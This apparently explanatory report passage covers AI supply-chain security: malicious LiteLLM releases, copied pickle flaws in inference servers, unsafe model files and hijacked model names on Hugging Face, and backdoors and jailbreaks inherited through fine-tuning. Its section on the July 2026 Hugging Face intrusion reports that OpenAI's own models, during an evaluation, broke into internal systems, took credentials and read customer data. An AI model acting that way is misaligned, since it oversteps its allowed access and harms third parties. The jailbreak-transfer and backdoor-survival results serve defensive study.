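The October release avoided this problem because, in the company's own account, LiteLLM's pipeline "built, signed and published" it. Someone could have checked the signature, found it valid and installed the malware. The check would have been correct, since the file did come from LiteLLM's release process and nobody had altered it afterwards. A signature doesn't show whether the process started from the right source code, or whether the engineers who appeared to approve the release really did.

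In November LiteLLM switched to keyless signing, which removes the need to store a long-term secret key. A trusted service instead issues a short-lived certificate that identifies the workflow that produced the file. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) tells users to check that the certificate names the release workflow in LiteLLM's release repository.

Keyless signing protects against the theft of a signing key, but it would probably not have exposed the October release. The attacker had changed where that repository fetched its code and then run the official release process, so a keyless signature would have confirmed that the official workflow had run.

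Users would have learned more by comparing the published package with the public source code. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared each older release with the matching version of its code on GitHub. This would have revealed a problem in both compromises, because the March malware was missing from the public code and the October malware came from a different repository.

Such comparisons cannot help if an attacker gets malicious code accepted into the public source. They are also harder when a package contains compiled code, which a program has translated into instructions for the computer, because someone has to repeat the translation under the same conditions and compare the results. LiteLLM says the October malware was compiled, and the company is moving parts of the library to Rust, a compiled language.

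A simpler precaution is to wait before installing new versions. Waiting until they had been public for a day would have protected users from both attacks, since PyPI blocked the March versions after about 40 minutes and the October version after 104 minutes. Dholakia and Jaff planned a similar waiting period for the packages their own build system uses. Waiting works only if someone else finds the problem first, and it also delays urgent security fixes.

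### Changes after October and the arrests

During the October attack, LiteLLM removed every member except one from its GitHub organisation. It then set out to revoke every token in its internal systems and supplier accounts, including those the attacker was not known to have reached. It replaced its signing key two days after the attack and later moved to keyless signing.

On 30 October the company published an explanation of why the March changes had failed and what it would do differently. Three days later, according to LiteLLM's list of announcements, it changed how often it publishes new versions and began a trial of a version with long-term support. The new schedule matters because, by October, pressure to release more often had led the developers to relax their approval rule. Trail of Bits, a security company, has since reviewed the code for vulnerabilities and proposed fixes. The review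 may help remove unintended flaws in the library, but fixing them would not have stopped an attacker who could replace the whole package.

Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group investigators linked to the March campaign. Martin mentions the charges in his article on the October compromise, but describes the October attacker as unidentified. Someone with no connection to TeamPCP could have used the exposed master key to carry out the October attack.

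## How do ordinary coding flaws spread between AI projects?

A developer's mistake reaches users through the project's normal releases, whereas the attackers who tampered with LiteLLM needed stolen credentials to reach its users. Other projects can then copy the flawed code, or several projects can misuse the same library in the same way. Two flaws in different projects can also be more dangerous together than either is alone.

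### Copied code in inference servers

An inference server is a program that runs a model and answers requests from applications. Large models often run across several computers that exchange messages, and several inference servers used a library called ZeroMQ for this. Its Python version includes a convenient function that receives a message and turns it into a Python object with pickle, Python's built-in tool for storing objects. Pickle can run code hidden in the data it reads, which is also why some model files are unsafe to load. If a server uses pickle on messages from anyone who can connect to it, a stranger can run programs on it.

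In 2024 researchers at the security company Oligo found this mistake in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications with language models. They then looked for it elsewhere and found it in five more projects. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, gives the state of the fixes at that time:

| Project | Fix | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data | October 2024 |
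| vLLM | Made a new engine without the flaw the default | May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | Added a check that the sender of a message has a secret key | May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes | Still open in November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | Still open in November 2025 |

The Hacker News (2025) traces the whole series to the flaw in Meta's framework, but the evidence of copying is stronger for some projects than for others. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Meta, NVIDIA and vLLM's developers may have made the mistake separately, because ZeroMQ includes the unsafe function as a shortcut and the danger is rarely mentioned in its documentation. Oligo adds that AI coding tools tend to repeat common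 examples, safe or not.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. This figure is not a count of vulnerable servers, because many other kinds of programs use ZeroMQ, often without pickle.

### Why dependency lists miss copied code

Companies usually look for known flaws by comparing a list of their installed packages with a public database of vulnerable versions. Suppose a company runs SGLang but not vLLM. When vLLM's developers fix a flaw in its message handling, the database gains an entry for older versions of vLLM. The company's scanner finds no match because vLLM isn't on its list, even though SGLang contains the same faulty code.

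A package manager records that one project needs another, but not that a developer has pasted in a file. The comment in SGLang's file names the source, but people have to open the file to see it. SGLang's developers would not receive vLLM's fix automatically. Someone has to notice the fix, recognise that it applies to the copy and make the same change by hand, which becomes harder as the two versions diverge.

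Seven months passed between Meta's fix and the fixes in vLLM and TensorRT-LLM. During that time, anyone who studied Meta's change could have searched other projects for the same mistake, as Oligo did. A public fix can therefore help attackers find other software with the same flaw, while the people running that software get no alert.

A database entry for each affected project would solve part of the problem. Oligo calls known flaws that have no entry in the public catalogue "shadow vulnerabilities". A package scanner cannot report them, even to a company that lists the affected project correctly. Tools that compare the code itself can find close copies but may miss rewritten ones.

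### One library, misused by three publishers

To load a model, a program needs the model's weights and a description of its structure. Hydra, a Python library that Meta maintains, can read such a description and build each part that it names. In January 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that three libraries used Hydra for this in an unsafe way:

- NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for developing AI models
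- Uni2TS, which Salesforce's forecasting models use
- FlexTok, an image-processing library from Apple and EPFL

Hydra can run ordinary Python functions named in a model's description, but these libraries' developers seem to have assumed that a description could name only parts of a model. An attacker who altered the description could therefore run code on the computer of anyone who loaded the model. Uni2TS and FlexTok stored their weights in safetensors, a format designed to hold no code, but this did not prevent the attack because the flaw was in how the libraries handled the description.

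Unit 42 notified the publishers in April 2025. FlexTok's developers changed their code in June, Salesforce released its fix on 31 July, and NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2. All three fixes restrict what a description can name. NVIDIA's also checks what each name refers to, because a harmless-looking name can refer to a dangerous function.

The flaw had been in NeMo since at least 2020. More than 700 models on Hugging Face used NeMo's format in January 2026, and models that rely on the three libraries had together been downloaded tens of millions of times. Unit 42 had found no attacks by December 2025. An attacker would have had to persuade people to load an altered model, but this may not be difficult on a hub where strangers routinely publish modified versions of popular models.

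The same flaw could appear in all three libraries without their developers copying code from one another. A dependency list would show that each library uses Hydra, but not whether it uses Hydra safely. NVIDIA and Salesforce each published an advisory about their own library, which would not alert the developers of a fourth library with the same flaw. In October 2025 Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra. Some of those uses may be safe, so someone would have to inspect each one.

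Hydra's developers could not easily remove the flaw, because other programs may depend on Hydra's ability to run functions. They added a warning to the documentation and wrote code to block a list of dangerous functions. Unit 42 found the block easy to evade, and no Hydra release included it as of January 2026. Hydra's developers warn users in the documentation not to rely on the block alone.

### Starlette and LiteLLM

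A serious flaw in LiteLLM, unrelated to the malicious releases, became public in April 2026. It affected versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 and was in a feature for previewing MCP servers, which are programs that give AI models access to tools and data. A preview request could include a command, which LiteLLM would run on the gateway's computer. Anyone with a valid gateway key could send such a request, even if the key gave them few other permissions. Version 1.83.7 allows only administrators to use the feature.

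The need for a key limited the danger until researchers found a way around that requirement in Starlette, a library that routes each web request to the right part of a program. LiteLLM and vLLM use Starlette, as does FastAPI, a popular tool for building web services. Starlette used the address in a request to choose which part of the program should answer, but it also rebuilt the full address for applications to read. The rebuilt address included a host name supplied by the sender, which Starlette did not check properly. A malformed host name could make the two addresses differ, so an application that read the rebuilt address might check the access rules for one page and then serve another.

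Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* reports that the company's researchers combined a flaw in LiteLLM with one in Starlette on 1 June. Together, the flaws let someone without a key run commands on a LiteLLM gateway and steal the provider keys stored there. The Hacker News (2026) gives severity scores of 6.5 out of 10 for the Starlette flaw, 8.7 for the LiteLLM flaw and 10 for the combination. A company that ranked its repairs by the separate scores could easily have left Starlette until later.

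Starlette's fix, version 1.0.1, came out on 21 May, after LiteLLM 1.83.7. Operators who had already updated LiteLLM still needed to update Starlette, because its flaw might let a stranger past other access checks. Updating only Starlette would have left the preview feature open to anyone with a valid key.

In June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that attackers were using the LiteLLM flaw. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* noted that nobody had confirmed whether they were also using the Starlette flaw. Penligent's *CVE-2026-48710* describes a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway that Microsoft investigated in August. The intruders had collected credentials and installed software to mine cryptocurrency, and Microsoft judged the break-in consistent with an attack combining both flaws. Penligent also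 reports that CISA confirmed on 2 September that attackers were using the Starlette flaw. The combined attack has probably happened, but Microsoft did not prove that these intruders had used both flaws.

### Was Starlette at fault?

The security company X41 D-Sec found the Starlette flaw in January 2026 while auditing vLLM. According to SecWest's *BadHost*, the discoverers consider it critical, and the official score of 6.5 understates the harm to applications that use Starlette. In *CVE-2026-48710*, the open-source software distributor Red Hat agrees with the official rating of moderate.

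In *CVE-2026-48710*, Starlette's maintainer, Trylesinski, places most of the blame on applications that based their access rules on the rebuilt address. He considers that design fragile even without this flaw, and points out that Starlette always ran the part of the program that the request had asked for. Many websites also sit behind another server that rejects malformed host names. The AI company Anyscale told customers in its *Security Advisory* (2026) that its own access checks were unaffected, but that customers' own applications might be at risk.

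These views are compatible because the official score covers only the library, while the discoverers were considering the systems built on it. A single score cannot describe the flaw's effect on every system, since it might reveal a harmless status page in one application and let an intruder run commands in another.

Starlette was the most efficient place for a fix, whoever was to blame. In *BADHOST* (2026), OSTIF, the non-profit that managed the vLLM audit, calls the problem a "responsibility gap": without a change to Starlette, thousands of projects would have had to protect themselves separately. Trylesinski and his colleagues did the work in their free time. Unlike SGLang's users, an organisation that depends on Starlette can find it in a package list and install the corrected version. But OSTIF warns that AI tools often bundle their own copies of Starlette, which a list of the packages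 installed on the main system can miss.

### How often do fixes fail?

Researchers found these cases by looking for them, so they don't show how common such flaws are. In *SoK*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took a broader sample of flaws in software for large language models. They started with popular, actively maintained projects on GitHub and collected 4,157 reports from vulnerability databases, security companies and huntr, a platform that rewards people for finding flaws in AI software. After removing duplicates, unrelated projects and older reports, they examined 597 by hand and kept 529 vulnerabilities in 75 projects, reported between January 2023 and October 2024.

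About half of the flaws (50.3%) were in the application layer, the software that connects models to users and other systems. The model layer, which includes tools for training, tracking and running models, had 42.7%, and the data layer had 7%. These shares partly reflect where people looked for flaws. Huntr supplied two-thirds of the 597 reports, and four projects accounted for a third of the 529 flaws, so the split does not show that a typical chat interface is riskier than a typical inference server.

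Fixes were available for 300 of the 529 flaws (56.7%). Of those fixes, 24 (8%) failed, which led to 34 further vulnerabilities. In LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to data, an attacker could trick a model into writing harmful code that the library would then run. The developers blocked code that contained certain patterns, but someone found a way to write harmful code without them. MLflow, the model-tracking tool, had a flaw that let attackers delete files outside the intended folder. A fix also failed there because it still misread some disguised file locations.

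The true failure rate is probably higher than 8%, because a failed fix looks like a successful one until someone finds a way around it. The 34 recurrences also do not measure how often flaws spread by copying, since Wang and colleagues traced them to failed fixes. The sample leaves out flaws that nobody had yet reported. For example, the Hydra flaw was in NeMo throughout the study period, but Unit 42 did not notify NVIDIA until 2025.

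Later cases suggest that one fix is often not enough. SGLang's fixes were incomplete. By June 2026 researchers had found another flaw in the way Starlette rebuilds addresses, which CIRCL's *CVE-2026-54282 (GCVE-0-2026-54282)* (2026) lists as fixed in version 1.3.0. Cherny's *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (2026) reported that NeMo could again run an attacker's code when someone imported a malicious model. This flaw had the same effect as the Hydra flaw but may have had a different cause, so it does not prove that NVIDIA's earlier fix failed.

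Later data also show that the number of known flaws is a poor guide to what attackers will exploit. Gateways such as LiteLLM accounted for only 10 of the 529 flaws that Wang and colleagues studied. Yet in 2026 attackers exploited at least three in LiteLLM alone: the preview flaw, an earlier one that gave access to its database, and a third that CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September. Callahan (2026), in *Three-of-Seven CISA KEV Additions Now Target AI Infrastructure*, counts three of the seven flaws added that day as AI-related: the LiteLLM flaw, the Starlette flaw, and one in Artifactory, a store for software packages that many teams outside AI also use.

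## How do unsafe model files reach applications?

A developer who keeps every library up to date can still run an attacker's code by loading a model. The risk depends on the format of the model's files and the settings the developer chooses.

### Why loading a model can run code

A trained model consists mostly of weights, which are large tables of numbers. A program needs a way to save these tables to disk and rebuild them later. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* notes that PyTorch, a popular library for building models, uses pickle for this by default.

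A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Some instructions supply data, such as a number or a piece of text, while others name a Python function and call it with values from the file. Pickle needs these calls to rebuild many objects, including the PyTorch tensors that hold a model's weights. But pickle does not normally restrict which functions a file can call, so an attacker can add an instruction that runs a system command as soon as someone loads the file. The other instructions can still rebuild the weights correctly, so the model works and the user has no obvious reason for suspicion. Python's official *pickle* documentation tells readers to "only unpickle data you trust".

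Hugging Face developed another format, safetensors, to hold only weights. Each file starts with an index that gives the name, shape and position of every table, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. To load it, a program reads the index and copies the numbers into memory. The file has no way to name a function, so its author cannot choose code for the user's computer to run. A bug in the loading program could still be dangerous, so an outside security audit mattered. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* also reports that the format loads about 100 times faster on an ordinary processor.

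Pickle remains common despite this alternative. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes pickle's use in major AI frameworks as pervasive. Many older models exist only as pickle files, and converting them is risky because the converter must first load the pickle file. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, the security company HiddenLayer used a malicious PyTorch model to demonstrate an attack on safetensors.

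Safetensors also does nothing about the numbers themselves, which can contain a backdoor.

### Settings that let code back in

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, includes the code for many common model designs. The developer of a new design can put its Python code in the model's repository. Transformers will run that code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true.

A new model design may not work without this option. But the option lets the repository's code run with the same access to files and passwords as the user's own program, even if the weights are in safetensors. If the program fetches the latest version of the repository each time, whoever controls the repository can also add harmful code months after the user inspected it.

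PyTorch's loading function has a restricted mode, `weights_only`, which blocks most of the functions that a pickle file might call. It also fails to load some harmless files, so developers have a reason to turn it off. Keras, another library for building models, has a `safe_mode` option that blocks code in Keras model files. Joblib, which many Python programs use to save simple models, relies on pickle, and its documentation warns people not to load files from sources they don't trust.

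### Where flagged models turn up

Nguyen and colleagues studied how far unsafe models spread after they appear on Hugging Face. They started with 16,977 models on the site that a scanner from the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The scanner had already covered 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, so it had flagged at most slightly over 1% of those it scanned. Some flags concern files that could run code during loading, as pickle files can. Others concern unsafe operations that run when someone uses the model, or backdoors built into its design.

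The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the exact names of these models. They also looked for software packages from the same repositories, models that others had fine-tuned from the flagged ones, and applications on Spaces, Hugging Face's hosting service. The last column of the table covers only the sentiment classifier described in the report's opening section.

| Route | Flagged models found there | Extent | The sentiment model |
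|---|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories | 449 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages | Packages from 5 repositories |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 | 419 models | 24 models |
| Applications on Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications | 82 applications |

The 5,040 repositories contained 21,313 mentions of flagged models. But 78% of the flagged models did not appear in any of them, and a few models accounted for much of the reuse. YOLO11, which detects objects in pictures, had 100 direct descendants. About half of the 419 fine-tuned models came from YOLO11, the sentiment model, and two language models, BARTBana and MedAlpaca.

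Few of the flagged models seem to have inherited their problem from a base model. Of the 3,765 that named a base model, only 57 named one that was also flagged. Many developers may have introduced the problem themselves by saving a fine-tuned model as a pickle file. But the scanner had not examined every base model, so some that were not flagged may also have been unsafe.

### One model on four routes

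The sentiment model classifies text in several languages as positive, negative or neutral. It had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in code more often than any other flagged model, apart from those made for testing. Its name appears 594 times in the 449 repositories, which include Spark NLP, a text-processing library, and Activepieces, a tool for automating routine tasks.

Activepieces is also an example of the second route. Its developers use the model in a plugin and publish ready-to-run container images built from the same code. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as evidence that the model has reached software used in production. But the plugin is written in TypeScript and pickle files are made for Python, so the plugin probably sends text to a copy of the model on another server. If so, the container image contains the model's name but not its weights, and a harmful instruction in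 the pickle file would run on the other server.

The 24 fine-tuned versions had 11,925 downloads, more than half the total for all 419 descendants. Only four had moved to safetensors, and several of the 20 still in the older format triggered warnings about the functions they call.

A fine-tuned model can inherit the original model's file format without inheriting an attacker's code. Fine-tuning software loads the original file, changes the weights in memory and writes a new file. Harmful code in the original file would run on the fine-tuner's computer, but the software would not normally copy it into the new file. The code could still reach the next user if the fine-tuner copied some of the original files unchanged, or if the code altered the new model before the fine-tuner published it.

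Some of the 82 applications on Spaces load the model directly, including one that analyses comments on YouTube videos. A harmful instruction would run on the server that hosts the application, not on visitors' computers. But an attacker who controlled the application could still read what visitors typed and change what they saw.

### From a mention to running code

The most-mentioned model is a tiny image generator that Hugging Face made for testing software. It appears 976 times in 350 repositories, mainly in automatic tests, and few if any products would use it. Such mentions can still pose a risk, since the attackers who reached LiteLLM in March stole its credentials from an automated build system. But they are weak evidence of what ordinary users are running.

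A flag is also weak evidence that someone meant harm. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* acknowledges that code inside model weights is not always malicious. An unsafe file from an honest developer does no harm unless someone tampers with it. Even models that do attack the user's computer may be experiments. In 2024 a scan found a model called goober2 that tried to give a remote computer control of any machine that loaded it. The remote address belonged to a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made the model. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, Karlo Zanki of the security company ReversingLabs thought two other malicious models looked more like tests of a new method than an active attack.

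To learn what programs do with flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They turned each file into a graph that shows how information moves through the program, and replaced the flagged model's name with a placeholder. They then used an algorithm to search for structures that recurred around the placeholder, and had 195 patterns after removing duplicates.

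In the simplest patterns, the developer passes the model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads it. In others, the name first goes into a variable or passes through a function the developer wrote, which makes it harder to connect the final loading step with the flagged model. In a fourth group, the code loads the model only under certain conditions, such as when no copy is already on the computer. None of these conditions tested whether the file was safe, and none of the 195 patterns included a check of where the model came from or whether anyone had altered it.

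This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon in public code, but it doesn't show that nobody makes them. The algorithm looked for common structures, so it would miss a check that only a few careful developers perform. The researchers also removed most text other than the models' names from the graphs, so a graph could omit a version identifier that a developer had written in the code to restrict the program to one exact version of a model. A company might also scan a model before copying it to its own servers, and the code that later loads the file would not show that scan.

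The researchers also checked whether the way a program loaded a model matched the danger that the scanner had reported. For 289 flagged models in the most common frameworks, it did in 553 of 554 relevant places in the code. In 533 of them, the danger was code that could run during loading. About half used functions that the researchers classed as having no safeguard, and the rest left out or turned off an available safeguard. In 48 places, the developer had explicitly allowed code from the model's repository to run.

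The near-perfect match does not mean that 99% of mentions are dangerous, because the researchers had already left out functions that only download a model and concentrated on frameworks where the reported problem could arise. They also counted a missing setting as unsafe, although the effect of omitting it depends on the library's version. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has used its restricted mode unless the developer turns it off, so code that omits the setting can be dangerous with an older version but much safer with a newer one.

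The study did not run any of the programs, so it cannot show how many of them would execute an attacker's code. Its searches also missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name from several parts. The 5,040 repositories are a reasonable measure of public interest in flagged models, and the 553 cases are a better guide to where an attack could work, but neither figure is a count of victims.

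Hugging Face displays warnings next to unsafe files on its website, but a program that fetches a model by name does not show its user that page. Nguyen and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software packages, which developers can check with dependency scanners.

### When a model's name changes hands

Attackers have exploited people's trust in familiar names. infosecge's *Fake OpenAI Model on HuggingFace Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* describes a real attack in which a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of an OpenAI model almost word for word. The repository reached Hugging Face's list of trending models and had about 244,000 downloads before people realised it contained password-stealing software.

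A careful user could have noticed that OpenAI did not own the account. In September 2025 Unit 42 described a problem it calls model namespace reuse, which is harder to spot because the model's full name is correct. Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's account name followed by the model's name. When an owner deleted an account, a stranger could register the same account name, upload a different model under the old model name and wait for programs to fetch it.

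The researchers illustrate the problem with an imaginary dental company whose model finds cavities in pictures of teeth. If the company deletes its account, programs that fetch the model stop working, which gives their owners a chance to notice and choose a replacement. If a stranger then takes the account's name, any program that still refers to it will start working again, but with the stranger's model.

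The owners get no such warning if another business buys the company and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs continue to work. The buyer may then delete the old account because it seems to be no longer needed. Once a stranger registers that account name and uploads a model under the old model name, the redirection stops and programs receive the stranger's version without interruption.

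Unit 42 found that this could also affect people who had never visited Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that let customers run models from a catalogue, both offered models from Hugging Face, including some from accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these account names for each service and uploaded a model containing code that would connect back to their own computers. When they ran the models through the two services, they gained access to the environments where the models were running.

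Google's environment was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, the researchers obtained the permissions of the service running the model, which gave them a way into the customer's Azure environment. They removed the harmful code after each demonstration.

Google's catalogue had marked the missing models as verified. This meant Google had checked that they would run on Vertex AI, but a customer could easily have thought it meant the models still came from their original authors. The valid signature on LiteLLM's October release could have misled users in a similar way.

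The researchers also found that thousands of open-source repositories contained names that a stranger could register, as did Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists. Some of the names were in default settings, so a user could load one of these models without choosing it.

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors have disappeared and prevents customers from deploying them. Attackers therefore have much less time to use an abandoned name. But if the scan checks only whether an account exists, it could miss a name that a stranger registers within hours of the account's deletion. Unit 42 also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but warned that the problem remained for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

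Developers can protect themselves by pinning the model to an exact version. Hugging Face identifies each version by a value calculated from its contents and history. A stranger's repository would not contain the pinned version, so the request would fail instead of delivering the wrong model. Developers can also keep their own copy of the model. Neither method helps if the model was already harmful when the developer chose it.

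### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

These precautions depend on the hub delivering the files it promised. An intruder who controlled the hub could replace models without taking over any account names. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), an intruder was active in the company's internal systems from 9 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that its own models carried out the intrusion during an internal evaluation.

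Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had read some internal datasets, obtained credentials for the company's services and moved through several groups of internal servers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates a more detailed report to 27 July. According to that report, the intruder also reached source control, where Hugging Face keeps its code, and read five customer datasets, which appeared to be connected with the evaluation, and some technical records of customers' searches. Hugging Face found that the intruder had read no other customer content.

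Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. The finding about packages is probably firmer, because a company can compare its own packages with the code it meant to publish. Hugging Face also hosts millions of models that other people made, and to check those it would have had to rely more on records of who had changed them.

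Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that the intruder may have been able to alter software even if none was altered. Users cannot tell from Hugging Face's account how close the intruder came to being able to change a public model. The company recovered a detailed record of about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, but the record may not be complete.

Hugging Face closed the flaw that the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. Someone who steals a token with permission to publish can upload a harmful model to the token owner's real account. The company had faced a related problem in 2024. *It’s official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reported that an intruder may have obtained secrets that users had stored on Spaces.

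The consequences would have been much worse if the intruder had replaced popular models. Programs that fetch the latest version would have received the altered files under the correct names and from the correct accounts. Specifying an exact version might not have helped, because Hugging Face's own servers supply that version too. Users could have detected the change only by comparing the file with an earlier copy or a fingerprint they already had. People who ran models from their own storage would have been safe until their next download.

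Tampering with Hugging Face's software could have reached even more people. Nguyen and colleagues found that programs built with Keras, TensorFlow and several other frameworks download models through the same Hugging Face functions. A malicious version of the library containing those functions could have stolen passwords from anyone who installed it, including people who loaded only safetensors files. The intruder's access to source control was therefore serious, even though no altered package came out. In October an attacker reached LiteLLM's users through its source repositories.

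Altered weights might have been the hardest change to reverse, because developers could have fine-tuned the altered models and published the results before anyone noticed. Restoring the originals on the hub would not have repaired those new models.

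## What does a fine-tuned model inherit from its base?

A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its base model, and training then changes it only as much as needed to fit the new data. The copy keeps most of the base's skills, which is why developers fine-tune, but it can also keep unwanted behaviour. Most research has been on backdoors, which an attacker has to plant, and on weakness to jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer requests its developers trained it to refuse.

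### Why old behaviour survives

Training proceeds in small steps. Each step lowers the model's loss on the new data, a number that is high when the model's outputs differ from the desired ones. Let g be the gradient of this loss, meaning the direction of change in the weights that would raise it fastest. A step of size η changes the weights by −ηg. Now let h be the gradient of a second loss, one that is low when the model still shows some old behaviour. To a first approximation, the step changes this second loss by:

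−η(g · h)

If g · h is zero, the step leaves the old behaviour unchanged, and if it is negative, the step weakens it. If g · h is positive, the step strengthens the old behaviour, even though the new data contains no example of it. The approximation works well for one small step, but the errors add up over many steps, so long training can disturb behaviour that a short run would leave intact.

Suppose Apertus, the Swiss base model, gave a dangerous answer whenever a question contained a certain nonsense phrase. The 534,000 medical examples in EPFL's dataset would almost certainly not include the phrase, so training on them would not directly penalise the dangerous answer. Fine-tuning might still change the behaviour as a side effect, because a model uses many of the same weights for different tasks.

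Experiments on robots support this account. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes backdoors in OpenVLA-7B, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. After users fine-tuned the model, backdoors in the parts that fine-tuning barely changes had an average success rate of 95.3%, compared with 10.8% for backdoors in the parts that change most. *ATAAT* (2026), also about robot models, offers the same explanation: weights that a new task does not use receive only small updates.

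Language models may not divide neatly into layers that fine-tuning changes and layers that it leaves alone. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, compared a Llama 2 model with five fine-tuned versions of it and found no layers that had clearly stayed the same. They argue that fine-tuning preserves how the model represents its input, meaning the patterns of numbers that it computes from a text. Using only those patterns in the base model, they could predict whether a jailbreak would also work on a fine-tuned version that the predictor had not been trained on. Predictions based on the deeper layers were right about 75% of the time or more.

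Most Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face are adapters, which add weights and leave the base model's weights unchanged. The added weights can change the model's behaviour but do not necessarily remove anything it inherits from the base.

### What erases it

Fine-tuning can erase old behaviour if the new data contradicts it or if training substantially changes the weights behind it. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier backdoor whose designers assumed that users would freeze part of the model. Its success rate fell from 99% to 0% when users retrained every layer. Fine-tuning could also erase the paper's own backdoor if the user's data contained most of the images that the attacker had altered, with the correct labels.

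Ordinary fine-tuning has no consistent effect on backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later training erased some backdoors in tool-using models, weakened others and left others intact. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot easily tell which has happened.

### Jailbreaks made on the base model

To measure inherited weakness to jailbreaks, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of mathematics problems. They then created jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests without using the fine-tuned models they planned to attack. An attacker working this way needs to know which base a company used but does not need access to the company's own model.

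The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that worked, averaged over the five models fine-tuned from each base. The second and third columns show results for a well-known general method. For the third, the researchers applied it to Llama 2 7B together with Vicuna, a derivative of Llama 2. The last column shows results for a method that Tan and colleagues designed to find jailbreaks that survive fine-tuning.

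| Base of the models under attack | General method, own base | General method, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna | Purpose-built method, own base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 40.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 0.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 1.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 19.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 9.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 2.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 9.8% | 67.2% |
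| Baichuan2 7B | 39.6% | 21.8% | 85.6% |

Jailbreaks made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna worked 40.2% of the time on models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B, but 9.2% of the time on average on models from the other seven bases. Jailbreaks made on those models' own bases worked 21.5% of the time on average. The comparison is imperfect, because the first set of jailbreaks used two source models and the second used one, and DeepSeek's derivatives do not fit the pattern. But when Tan and colleagues also tested the general method with each base as the only source, a model's own base was a significantly better source than an unrelated one.

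Whether a jailbreak transfers between models seems to depend more on shared weights than on a shared family name. Meta trained the smaller and larger Llama 2 models separately, and jailbreaks developed on the smaller one worked only 0.6% of the time on derivatives of the larger one. Those derivatives were also the hardest to attack with jailbreaks developed on their own base, so their general resistance may explain part of the low success rate.

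Many of the purpose-built method's jailbreaks also worked more than 60% of the time on models from an unrelated base. Those made on Llama 2 13B succeeded about 37% of the time on average on models from other bases, compared with 62% on a model fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B itself. In one case, jailbreaks made on Qwen 7B worked better on a DeepSeek derivative than on a Qwen one. Some of the method's success therefore comes from weaknesses that many language models share, and the rest from inheritance.

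Keeping a fine-tuned model private gave some protection against the general method, which worked about 50% of the time on average when the researchers applied it directly to the fine-tuned models and 22% when they had only the base models. The purpose-built method worked 76% of the time on average with only the base models, so privacy would have been little help against it.

Without a jailbreak, both the base models and the fine-tuned ones refused almost every harmful request, so these results do not simply reflect fine-tuned models forgetting how to refuse. The purpose-built method worked about as well on models with adapters as on fully fine-tuned ones. Further training on human preferences, a common way to make models safer, reduced the method's success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points. On two models with 70 billion parameters, it worked 52% to 64% of the time, but the researchers fine-tuned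 those only with adapters, so the effect of full fine-tuning at that size is unknown.

### Images that stopped working

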